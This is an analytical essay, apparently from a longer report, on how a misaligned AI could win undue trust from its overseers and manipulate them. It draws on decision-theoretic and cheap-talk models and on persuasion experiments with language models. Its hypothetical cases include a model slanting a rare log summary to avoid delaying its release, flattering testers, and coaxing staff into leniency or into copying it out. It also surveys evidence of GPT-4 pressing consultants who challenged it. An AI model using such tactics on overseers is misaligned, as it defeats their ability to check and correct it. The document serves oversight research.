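Some people who worry about AI persuasion have something like bribery in mind. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the most effective method is to bribe or blackmail people and convince them that you will follow through. On this view, you don't need to persuade them that what you want is good. But a promised bribe works only on people who believe the promise, so an overseer's disbelief would be a good defence.

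*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, describes a kind of influence that this defence would miss. It argues that a very capable AI would be right about most things, so trusting it would usually be in your own interest, and the main question would be whether you noticed the rare occasions when it misled you. The post says people are wrong to imagine a persuasive AI as a salesman, who wants something from you and whom you can refuse.

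In the post's example, a politician's AI wants to turn them against a longtime adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician learned to listen to it. Now it reports that the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think tank's report and many letters from constituents seem to support this, but much of this material comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find.

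The politician has no special reason to doubt this claim, since many of the AI's surprising claims have turned out to be true. Doubting all of them would slow the politician down, and the post predicts that people who distrust such systems will lose out to people who don't. It also suggests that the AI might seldom need to lie outright, because it could emphasise some evidence and leave out the rest.

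These predictions are about AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and speed up AI research 100-fold. The post also assumes that the AIs are misaligned, that they may collude with one another and that nobody has taken precautions. Even then, it doesn't predict that they will convince people of absurdities such as 1 + 1 = 3.

One commenter replied that politicians already rely on technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that this has not been fatal to democracies. The post's author answered that human advisers have had trouble influencing many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advised still did most of the important thinking. An AI that summarises documents and conversations would control much of what a politician sees. The commenter then agreed that politicians would be strongly tempted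 to defer to such capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word, since the argument hardly depends on the AI being persuasive.

The commenter seems to be right about the word, which makes the argument more worrying for overseers. If competence is enough, an AI could gain undue trust without a special talent for manipulation, and an overseer watching for a sales pitch wouldn't hear one. French and Raven would call this influence through competence expert power.

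Overseers are better placed than the politician in one respect, because checking the AI is their job. But they also have deadlines, and a model that reliably summarises its own test logs saves them a lot of time. Suppose a misaligned model summarises 499 of 500 logs accurately and slants the other because an accurate summary would delay its release. An overseer who checks one summary in 20 at random has a 5% chance of checking the slanted one. Each accurate summary they check gives them another reason to check fewer, even though a model that lies only when it matters would pass nearly all the same checks as an honest one.

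## The view that doubt about promises returns as doubt about sincerity

An evaluator might soften a report because they think the model would run medical research well. They expect no payment, but patients benefit only if the model does that research after its release. The evaluator is relying on a belief about what the AI wants instead of a promise of money, and the AI may be the main source of that belief.

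This suggests a view between the other two. An overseer who distrusts an AI's promises has much the same reasons to distrust what it says about its own aims, and this doubt protects the overseer from being won over by conviction. It protects less well against attachment and flattery, because the overseer enjoys them straight away.

### What a cause is worth when the AI may be insincere

The basic calculation treated V as a value the overseer already has. That is wrong for a cause, which gains nothing if the AI drops it after its release. Let V now stand for what the cause is worth to the overseer if the AI really pursues it, and let q be the chance that the AI's stated aims are its real ones. Then q × V replaces p × B, and the overseer helps only if

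q × V > C.

Suppose the cause is worth 200,000 to the overseer, the breach has an expected cost of 50,000, and the overseer starts with a q of 20%. Helping is then worth 0.2 × 200,000 = 40,000, so the overseer refuses. The overseer would help only if q rose above 25%.

A shared aim is still easier to believe in than a promised payment. To reward an overseer, the AI has to give something up, whereas an AI that pursues its own aims is only doing what it already wants, so q can reasonably be 20% when p was 1%. But the developer may still retrain the AI or replace it with a successor that has other aims, and the example doesn't account for either possibility.

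Now suppose the overseer tests the AI, perhaps by giving it an apparent chance to divert research money to its own purposes. A sincere AI passes 90% of the time and an insincere one 30% of the time. Out of 100 AIs, 18 of the 20 sincere ones pass, and so do 24 of the 80 insincere ones. For an AI that has passed, q, the probability that it is sincere, is 18 / 42, or about 43%. Helping is now worth about 86,000, so the overseer helps, even though the AI is still more likely insincere than not.

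On these figures the gamble is reasonable, because the cause is worth four times the cost. But the figures leave out most of what an insincere AI might do with the help. Suppose it would do further damage that the overseer values at H. The overseer should then help only if

q × V − (1 − q) × H > C.

Once the AI has passed the test, this requires H, the damage from a misaligned AI at large, to be below 62,500. Someone who values the cause at 200,000 would probably put H much higher and should still refuse. The overseer most at risk thinks hard about the good the AI could do without considering what it would do if it were lying.

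Conviction can also lower C. In the earlier example, 30,000 of the 50,000 came from the overseer's sense of doing wrong. If that sense shrinks only in proportion to q, 24,000 of it remains when q is 20%, so C is 44,000 and the overseer narrowly refuses. If it vanishes completely, C falls to 20,000 and the overseer helps without any test. A 20% chance is a poor reason to feel completely in the right, but people don't always adjust their consciences in proportion to the odds.

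### Why "I share your aims" changes nothing

Instead of taking a test, the AI could tell the overseer that it shares their aims. An insincere AI that wanted the overseer's help would say the same thing. If all 100 AIs say it, 20 of them are sincere, and q stays at 20%.

Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing to make them, and they bind no one and can't be checked. *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts them with two kinds of evidence that are harder to fake. People can choose which diplomas to display but presumably don't forge them, and a celebrity who endorses a bad product may lose some of their reputation. A friend, by contrast, can leave a message with almost no effort and put anything in it.

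*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) sets out the general argument. Suppose a speaker wants the same thing from the listener whatever the truth is. If one message worked better than the others, the speaker would always send it, and a listener who understood this would learn nothing from hearing it. Little also shows that no message or test can raise a rational listener's belief on average. In the example, the 42 AIs that pass end up at 43% and the 58 that fail drop to about 3%, so the average stays at 20%. Even so, the overseer helps 24 insincere AIs because of the test, when they would otherwise have helped none.

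A speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can do better. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed speaker and a listener who has to act on what the speaker says. They found that the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that talk is more informative when their interests are closer.

Their model has a simple version that can be worked out by hand. Suppose an AI knows how much freedom it can safely have, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), while to the overseer every value is equally likely. Call the safe amount θ and the amount the overseer grants y. The overseer wants y to equal θ, and the AI wants b more than that. Each of them loses the square of the distance from what they want:

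overseer: −(y − θ)²  AI: −(y − θ − b)²

Exact reports can't work, because if the overseer took every number at face value, the AI would add b to it. But a choice between "low" and "high" can work. Let x be the line between the two. On hearing "low" the overseer grants the middle of the low range, x/2, and on hearing "high" they grant (1 + x)/2. For the AI to report honestly on both sides of the line, it has to be indifferent when the truth is exactly x. The amount it wants there, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two grants:

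x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 and 0.65. An AI that can safely have only 0.1 would like 0.2, so it reports "low" because 0.65 is much more than it wants. The line moves down as b grows and reaches zero when b is 1/4. The AI then says "high" whatever the truth is, and the overseer learns nothing. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the same cut-off. Finer reports are possible only if the AI's interests are closer to the overseer's. By the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the AI can report three ranges only if b is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24.

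Longer conversations help a little. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes how a second round of talk and a lottery that neither side controls alone make informative talk possible up to a b of 1/√8, or about 0.35. Once b reaches 1/2, even a mediator can't make talk informative.

Nobody can measure b for a real AI, and the 1/4 figure depends on the assumptions of this simple version. Still, talk can become worthless well before the two sides want opposite things.

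The underlying problem is again that the AI can't bind itself. *On the Price of Transparency* finds that a biased speaker who could commit to a reporting rule in advance would choose to tell the whole truth. Vagueness makes the overseer's grants of freedom less accurate, which hurts both sides, and it can't raise the average amount of freedom the AI gets. Even a biased AI might therefore want to be honest before it knew what it would have to report, but have a reason to exaggerate once it knew.

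Crawford and Sobel's listener knows how biased the speaker is, but an overseer has to work that out. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models someone who delegates decisions to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned, when neither kind can commit itself or offer verifiable signals. The misaligned AI sends each message as often as the aligned one would, but lies about which cases call for it. For example, a misaligned model might flag 3% of its logs as worrying, just as an honest model would, but flag the wrong ones, so an overseer couldn't tell the two apart by counting flags.

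### Evidence from what the AI does

Actions can be better evidence than words. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the decision whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In these models, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. A dishonest partner can do this too, and then exploit the trust when there is enough to gain from betrayal.

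Repeated tests add evidence of sincerity only if an insincere AI that passed one could still fail the next. The overseer's starting odds are 1 to 4 that the AI is sincere. If each test gives an insincere AI an independent 70% chance of failing, each pass multiplies those odds by 90 / 30 = 3. After three passes the odds are 27 to 4, which puts q at 87%. But if the insincere AIs that passed the first test did so because they recognised it as a test, they will probably recognise the next two as well, and three passes would then be no stronger evidence than one.

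A more reliable test would be to ask for something that only a sincere AI would give up. In Little's account, a costly signal separates sincere speakers from insincere ones if a sincere speaker loses less by sending it than the listener's cooperation is worth, and an insincere one loses more. For example, a model that says it only wants cures could help build a more controllable model to replace it in the research. A sincere AI would lose little, since patients would still get the cures, but the change would ruin the plans of an AI that wants power for itself. The developer would have to accept the offer, though, because an insincere AI might make it in the hope that a touched overseer would decline. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) is more pessimistic about such signals, and argues that an AI can dilute any of them by merely appearing competent.

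### Arguments that an overseer can check

An overseer can accept a proof without trusting the AI that produced it. If the model proposes a drug and a laboratory confirms that it works, the result stands whatever the model's aims. Kelman tied internalisation to the speaker's credibility, but a checkable argument can persuade people without that credibility.

Checkable evidence also makes silence informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Little gives an example in which the quality of the speaker's news ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose only speakers above 0.5 show their evidence. Listeners will assume that a silent speaker is at 0.25 on average, so a speaker at 0.4 does better by showing its evidence too. That makes silence look even worse, and in theory this continues until everyone discloses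 what they have. An overseer can use the same reasoning only if they know what evidence exists. They can assume the worst if a model's summary leaves out a test they have heard of, but they can't conclude anything from the omission of a test they don't know about.

Whether an argument can be checked also depends on who is checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* notes that the effort of verification varies with a person's competence in the subject and their understanding of AI. An evaluator who can easily check code may have no way to check an argument about cancer biology. Unless they find someone who can, they can accept it only by trusting the AI.

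The argument for releasing an AI usually has a part that nobody can check. Suppose the evaluator verifies every step of the model's drug research plan. The developer could then carry out the plan with the model still under supervision. The more of the plan people can check, the less they need a free AI to carry it out. To justify releasing the model, the evaluator also has to believe that it would follow the plan once it was free, and no experiment on a drug can show that.

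Reading the AI's reasoning may not settle the question either. In the user study *AI and My Values* (2026), 65% of participants accepted that an AI can understand human values, but only 35% believed that it can have them. Some who could see the AI's reasoning couldn't tell whether its explanations served their interests or a hidden objective. Overseers have better tools than these users, including access to a model's training data and monitoring records. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which suggests that AI agents could cooperate by revealing their values to one another, lists as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming principled commitments.

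There is a bigger gap in this view. Some arguments favour an AI without depending on its aims at all. An overseer might become convinced that the developer is reckless and ought to fail, or that shutting down a model is wrong in itself. Sabotaging the developer or sparing the model then achieves what the overseer wants even if the AI lied about everything it planned to do. If this is worth W to the overseer, they help when

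W + q × V > C,

and if W is above 50,000, setting q to zero won't stop them. They can still ask whether the developer really hid an accident, say, but a misaligned AI may have true and checkable accusations to offer. Doubt about sincerity protects best against an AI that asks people to trust it with power, and much less against one that gives them reasons to turn on their employer.

### Whether affection and praise have to be sincere

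A tester may enjoy a model's praise the way people enjoy a waiter's friendliness, without supposing that it means much. The benefit v is immediate, so it isn't multiplied by q, and the condition is still v > C. Another tester may value the praise as evidence of their ability. Insincere praise is worthless to this tester, because praise that a model gives everyone provides no information about anyone. Most people probably want some of both, and experiments with insincere praise have tried to measure how much of its effect remains when people recognize that it is insincere.

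Suppose a tester's v is 5,000, and 3,000 of that depends on the tester believing the praise. Doubt can remove the 3,000, but the remaining 2,000 still exceeds the expected cost of 1,000 for describing a worrying answer as "unusual". The model can also raise the tester's standing by praising them to colleagues who believe the praise, even if the tester doesn't.

The effect of doubt on attachment depends on whether the overseer wants affection from the model or feels it for the model. An engineer who wants the model to be fond of them needs to believe, to some extent, that it is, although feelings can be stronger than the belief behind them, as when people cry at films. An engineer who is fond of the model and wants to keep it from harm doesn't need it to be fond of them, so doubting its affection won't weaken this attachment much. Doubt about whether the model can be harmed is more relevant.

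Flattery works like a promise when it leads the tester to expect a future benefit. A tester who enjoys being the model's favourite interpreter today may also imagine advising it after its release, when far more people would want to understand it. That role depends on whether the AI still wants an interpreter by then. If the tester values the role at 500,000 and puts the chance of getting it at 1%, it adds 5,000 to the case for leniency, as much as all the praise. At 0.1% it adds only 500. Doubt about the AI's future behaviour therefore weakens this part of the flattery's effect, provided the tester notices the expectation. They may not, because the AI hasn't offered them anything. A remark about how much the two of them could do together would be enough to encourage the hope, and even a tester who would report a bribe at once might not think to report the remark.

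The same can happen with attachment. An engineer who delays a shutdown keeps the relationship for another day whatever the model intends, but one who copies the model to an outside machine so that the two can stay together is relying on how the model will behave later.

### Persuaded or manipulated

An AI's aims might be good, and an overseer who comes to share them may be right to do so. Overseers are supposed to respond to evidence, including evidence in the AI's favour, so a change of mind is not always a failure of oversight. That depends on whether the AI informed the overseer's judgement or bypassed it.

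Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Doubt about sincerity is a natural defence against trickery, which works by giving people false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or bad reasons, but it does little against pressure. The target of a guilt trip often knows what the other person wants, and the encyclopedia notes that charm offensives don't seem to involve trickery either. If a model seems wounded by every harsh report, its overseer may recognise the pressure and still write a gentler one.

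Good arguments don't rule out manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie and spends two months winning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that you can easily verify. They then have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Everything you believed was true and you had good reasons to believe it, but Gorin argues that they were manipulating you all along. In another case, a politician who cares only about global warming wins an election by arguing persuasively for other, popular policies, then pursues an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. An AI could likewise deliver the promised medical research and also use its freedom for something else. An overseer who set q by asking only whether the AI would do the research would miss that risk.

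Gorin's cases show why checking each argument isn't enough. An overseer can be right to accept every claim an AI makes and still be wrong to trust it, because a patient liar would have made the same claims. It helps to ask whether an AI with bad aims would have been just as likely to behave the same way. Such an AI would usually be just as likely to give a sound argument about a drug, so the overseer should believe the argument but leave q unchanged. Warmth and compliments usually don't justify changing q either, for the same reason. The test in the example raised q only because insincere AIs passed it less often than sincere ones.

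It is also unclear whether an AI has to intend any of this for it to count as manipulation. A system that learns what wins people's approval might come to flatter or pressure them without a humanlike plan to do so. The encyclopedia describes several responses, from dropping the requirement of intent to saying that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's account, which the entry discusses, seems to fit best. He describes manipulators as careless about whether their methods show people real reasons. An AI that simply repeats whatever has worked on its overseers would meet that description.

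Manipulating an overseer may be objectionable even if the AI's aims are good. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and the encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But many think it remains objectionable even when it benefits the person manipulated. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you instead of leaving you free to choose. There is also a practical objection, because the organisation relies on the overseer to tell good aims from bad ones. An AI that gets past the overseer by a method that would work equally well for bad aims has removed that check, even if its own aims are good.

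Outsiders can find it as hard to distinguish honest conviction from successful manipulation as to distinguish cultural capture from "plain old ideology", as Kwak calls it in the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*. Kwak compares policy to football, where a failed gamble on fourth down doesn't prove that the decision to gamble was bad. Similarly, a model's behavior after release doesn't prove whether the overseer judged it well or was manipulated. Investigators would learn more from what the overseer checked before deciding and which of the AI's claims the overseer took on trust.

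## Can an AI's arguments change the minds of people who are on their guard?

An overseer who suspects an AI of hiding its aims may still find its arguments convincing. Mercier expects suspicion to protect people quite well, and human campaigners barely change anyone's vote shortly before a general election. Conversations with AI models have much larger effects on opinion. Yudkowsky's role-played trials of whether an AI could persuade a human gatekeeper drew attention to the problem in the early 2000s, but researchers can now test real models on thousands of people. Participants in most of these experiments had no particular reason to be wary. In a few, researchers gave them a reason, and the models became less persuasive but still changed opinions.

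### What a ten-minute conversation can do

The largest experiments come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of the models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The model had instructions to win them over to a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

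A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 11.8 points compared with the control group. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also compared eight persuasive strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal stories. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. An overseer watching for emotional appeals or personally tailored arguments would therefore miss the most effective approach, which looks like a well-informed answer.

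The models often made inaccurate claims. The researchers' automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

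The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. Overseers who check facts would often catch a persuasive model in a mistake, but a model that made as many claims and got them right would probably be just as persuasive.

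A model can also become more persuasive without any plan to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. A developer who selected the replies that a model's evaluators liked best might make the model more persuasive in a similar way by accident.

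Newer models can be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several groups of human persuaders on ten UK policy issues. Most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The effects below are relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

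| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. An overseer may therefore remove much of a model's advantage by making it write briefly, but the model would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

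The participants were bad at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and they had no particular reason to check the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. An auditor would have a reason to check, but couldn't check 37 claims in 14 minutes, the typical length of these conversations.

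Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters for overseers because they may talk to the same model every working day.

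### Wrong answers and hidden aims

It is hard to say whether someone who changes their mind about housing policy has made a mistake, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with verifiable answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

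People working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Their accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. Claude's arguments lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders' did. Claude was also better at leading people to the right answer, raising their accuracy to 82.4%, compared with 78.0% for human persuaders.

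The quiz takers were somewhat on their guard, because the researchers had told them that their partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful. They also became warier with experience. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than others followed a human, but the gap shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

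Claude seems to have lost influence particularly when people caught it in an error. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A second model, DeepSeek v3, lost credibility in much the same way, but human persuaders did not. If the drop occurred only because confident people are harder to persuade, it should have appeared with human persuaders too.

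This supports the idea that distrust can spread from one claim to others. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people plenty of chances to catch it. The model in the earlier example slanted one log summary in 500, so an overseer might work with it for a year without catching it.

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), comes closer to that kind of misaligned AI, because the persuasion was hidden inside useful advice. In the study, called PUPPET, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o about everyday matters such as money, privacy or relationships. In some conversations the model had secret instructions to steer the user towards something harmful, such as relying on it emotionally or spending more on sponsored products. In others it was secretly told to steer them towards something beneficial, and in the rest it had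 no hidden aim. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten turns of conversation.

With a hidden aim, the model moved beliefs by an average of 5.8 points in the intended direction, compared with 1.4 points without one. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). The model moved people by about 10 points when its aim was harmful, but had no detectable effect when its aim was beneficial. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agreed with the beneficial positions, which left little room to move them. The model may therefore have seemed more persuasive with harmful aims only because people started further from those positions. Giving it personal information about the user made no significant difference, much as in the political experiments.

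GPT-4o could also estimate from a transcript how much someone's belief had changed, and its estimates correlated with the real changes at 0.46. A model might therefore be able to partly tell whether its approach to an overseer was working. A developer could use this ability to find conversations that may have influenced its overseers.

The PUPPET participants came for advice, not knowing that the model might be working against them. Shen and colleagues also kept the possible harms mild, held only one session with each person, and relied on self-reported beliefs. An overseer is supposed to look for hidden aims, so results from people who weren't looking for them probably overstate the danger in a single conversation.

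### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told one group that an expert AI had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers were a partial exception, because they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

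An AI label doesn't help much in conversation either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot running on a GPT-5.6 model, which argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of participants in every group realised that they had been talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Overseers always know this too, but that knowledge alone probably gives them little protection.

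A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's prompt, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an instruction to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points. They reported silently arguing against it more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't cut it short, and wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group.

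Overseers can't count on this kind of disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's purpose because they had written it into the instructions. If an AI has picked up an unwanted aim in training, its developer may not know what the aim is, and the AI's instructions won't reveal it.

A general warning can also make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1 or other political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in opinion by about 46%. In the second experiment, also telling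 some participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The combined estimate for both kinds of warning was a reduction of 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

An overseer may therefore get some protection from knowing that an AI might be trying to persuade them, even without knowing what it wants. Whether halving the effect is enough depends on how close the overseer already is to giving in. In the earlier example, an overseer put the chance that the AI was sincere at 20%, and would have helped it at anything above 25%. Suppose a persuasive conversation would raise this estimate by 12 points, and a warning halves the increase. (Agreement ratings aren't probabilities, so this is only an illustration.) The overseer ends up at 32% without the warning and 26% with it, and so helps the AI in both cases.

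Warnings may also protect overseers less at work than they protected participants in these experiments. The participants read the warning just before the conversation, but an overseer may have heard it hundreds of times, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect of their disclosure might weaken as people get used to it. Orchinik and Rand tested political attitudes, and point out that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Much of what an overseer has to decide is factual, such as whether a model switched off a monitor deliberately or because of a bug.

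A warning could also make people reject good arguments. The warned participants did not report significantly less trust in AI generally, which suggests they hadn't dismissed it altogether. But Orchinik and Rand leave open whether warned people become better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones, or just resist both. An evaluator who resisted both would sometimes report a harmless bug as sabotage. After a few false alarms, the developer might ignore the evaluator's reports.

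### Whether expertise helps

Overseers usually know more about AI than the people in these experiments, but there is little evidence that expertise makes people much harder to persuade. Gallegos and colleagues found that the AI label made no more difference to readers who knew about the policy, had more education or had more experience with AI than it did to other readers. So better-informed readers didn't use the label to protect themselves, but the result doesn't show how persuadable they were.

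In the experiments with elite debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. It was 5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge and 7.0 at the 25th. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't measure how far knowledgeable people changed their minds. Someone who knows more than most people about an issue is also far from being a specialist. The results don't show how well expert debaters would resist an AI either, because the debaters in these experiments did the persuading.

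A study of management consultants comes closer to oversight, because its participants were professionals trying to check an AI's work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes how researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick watched Boston Consulting Group employees use GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetorical tactics in GPT-4's replies.

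When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, more intensely the harder the consultant pushed. It first produced more statistics and analysis to support its original answer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the consultants hadn't asked for much of this material and that it could overwhelm them. If they persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough and open, but kept to its conclusion. If they still objected, it combined claims about its own credibility with further arguments and attempts to build rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to supply any financial data.

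Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the sample size as 244 consultants, while Walsh counts 72. Walsh describes the 72 as consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they appear to be the roughly 30% of the larger group who challenged it in the chat. The other 172 may have checked the output in some other way rather than simply accepting it.

The researchers observed what GPT-4 wrote when people challenged it, but they did not show how often it changed the consultants' minds, and Walsh gives no figure for how many accepted a wrong recommendation. There is also no comparison with consultants who questioned a model that simply reconsidered its answer. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, suggests that people may accept the output because they are persuaded or because they are worn down. A worn-out overseer could approve a result while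 still believing it was wrong, and a warning about persuasive AI wouldn't do much to prevent that.

GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models may respond to challenges quite differently. But unlike the political experiments, this study gave people a business problem to solve, and GPT-4 became persuasive when the consultants tried to check its answers. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards engaging replies. Overseers do much of their work by questioning models, and each question gives the model another chance to argue for its answer. In the political experiments, persuasion tended to increase with the number of claims, so an overseer who keeps asking for justification may become more convinced without having verified anything.

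### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily make them act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The experiments involved 14,779 UK adults and petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

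The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the versions tested, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18), and neither was statistically significant. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the model could combine several techniques, including helping people plan how they would act and asking for small commitments first.

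Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. If overseers respond the same way, an AI would find it easiest to get action from someone who already sympathised with it. For example, an evaluator who had long thought the developer reckless might need encouragement to act rather than new arguments.

AI models can also persuade people to give up money. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After talking with Claude or a canvasser, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later,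 neither effect was detectable.

These are real actions, but they take very little money or effort. In the running example, a serious breach has an expected cost of 50,000, and a £1 donation is almost no evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into that. Most people also approve of signing petitions and giving to charity, and none of the participants had to betray an employer or hide what they had done. The results are more relevant to small favours, since calling a worrying answer "unusual" may take an evaluator little more effort than signing a petition. A change of opinion may also be enough to make an evaluator write a lenient report in good faith, since that doesn't require talking them into any breach.

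These experiments also differ from oversight in that people talked to the AI only briefly. Researchers often point out that few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a political chatbot unless someone paid them. This may limit AI persuasion among the public, but an overseer's employer pays them to keep talking to the model, often for months. That longer contact could make overseers harder or easier to persuade. They have more chances to catch the model in an error, which made the quiz takers warier, but if it makes few errors, they also have more time to get used to believing it. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show which effect would matter more.

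## Do people break their duty for a cause without being paid?

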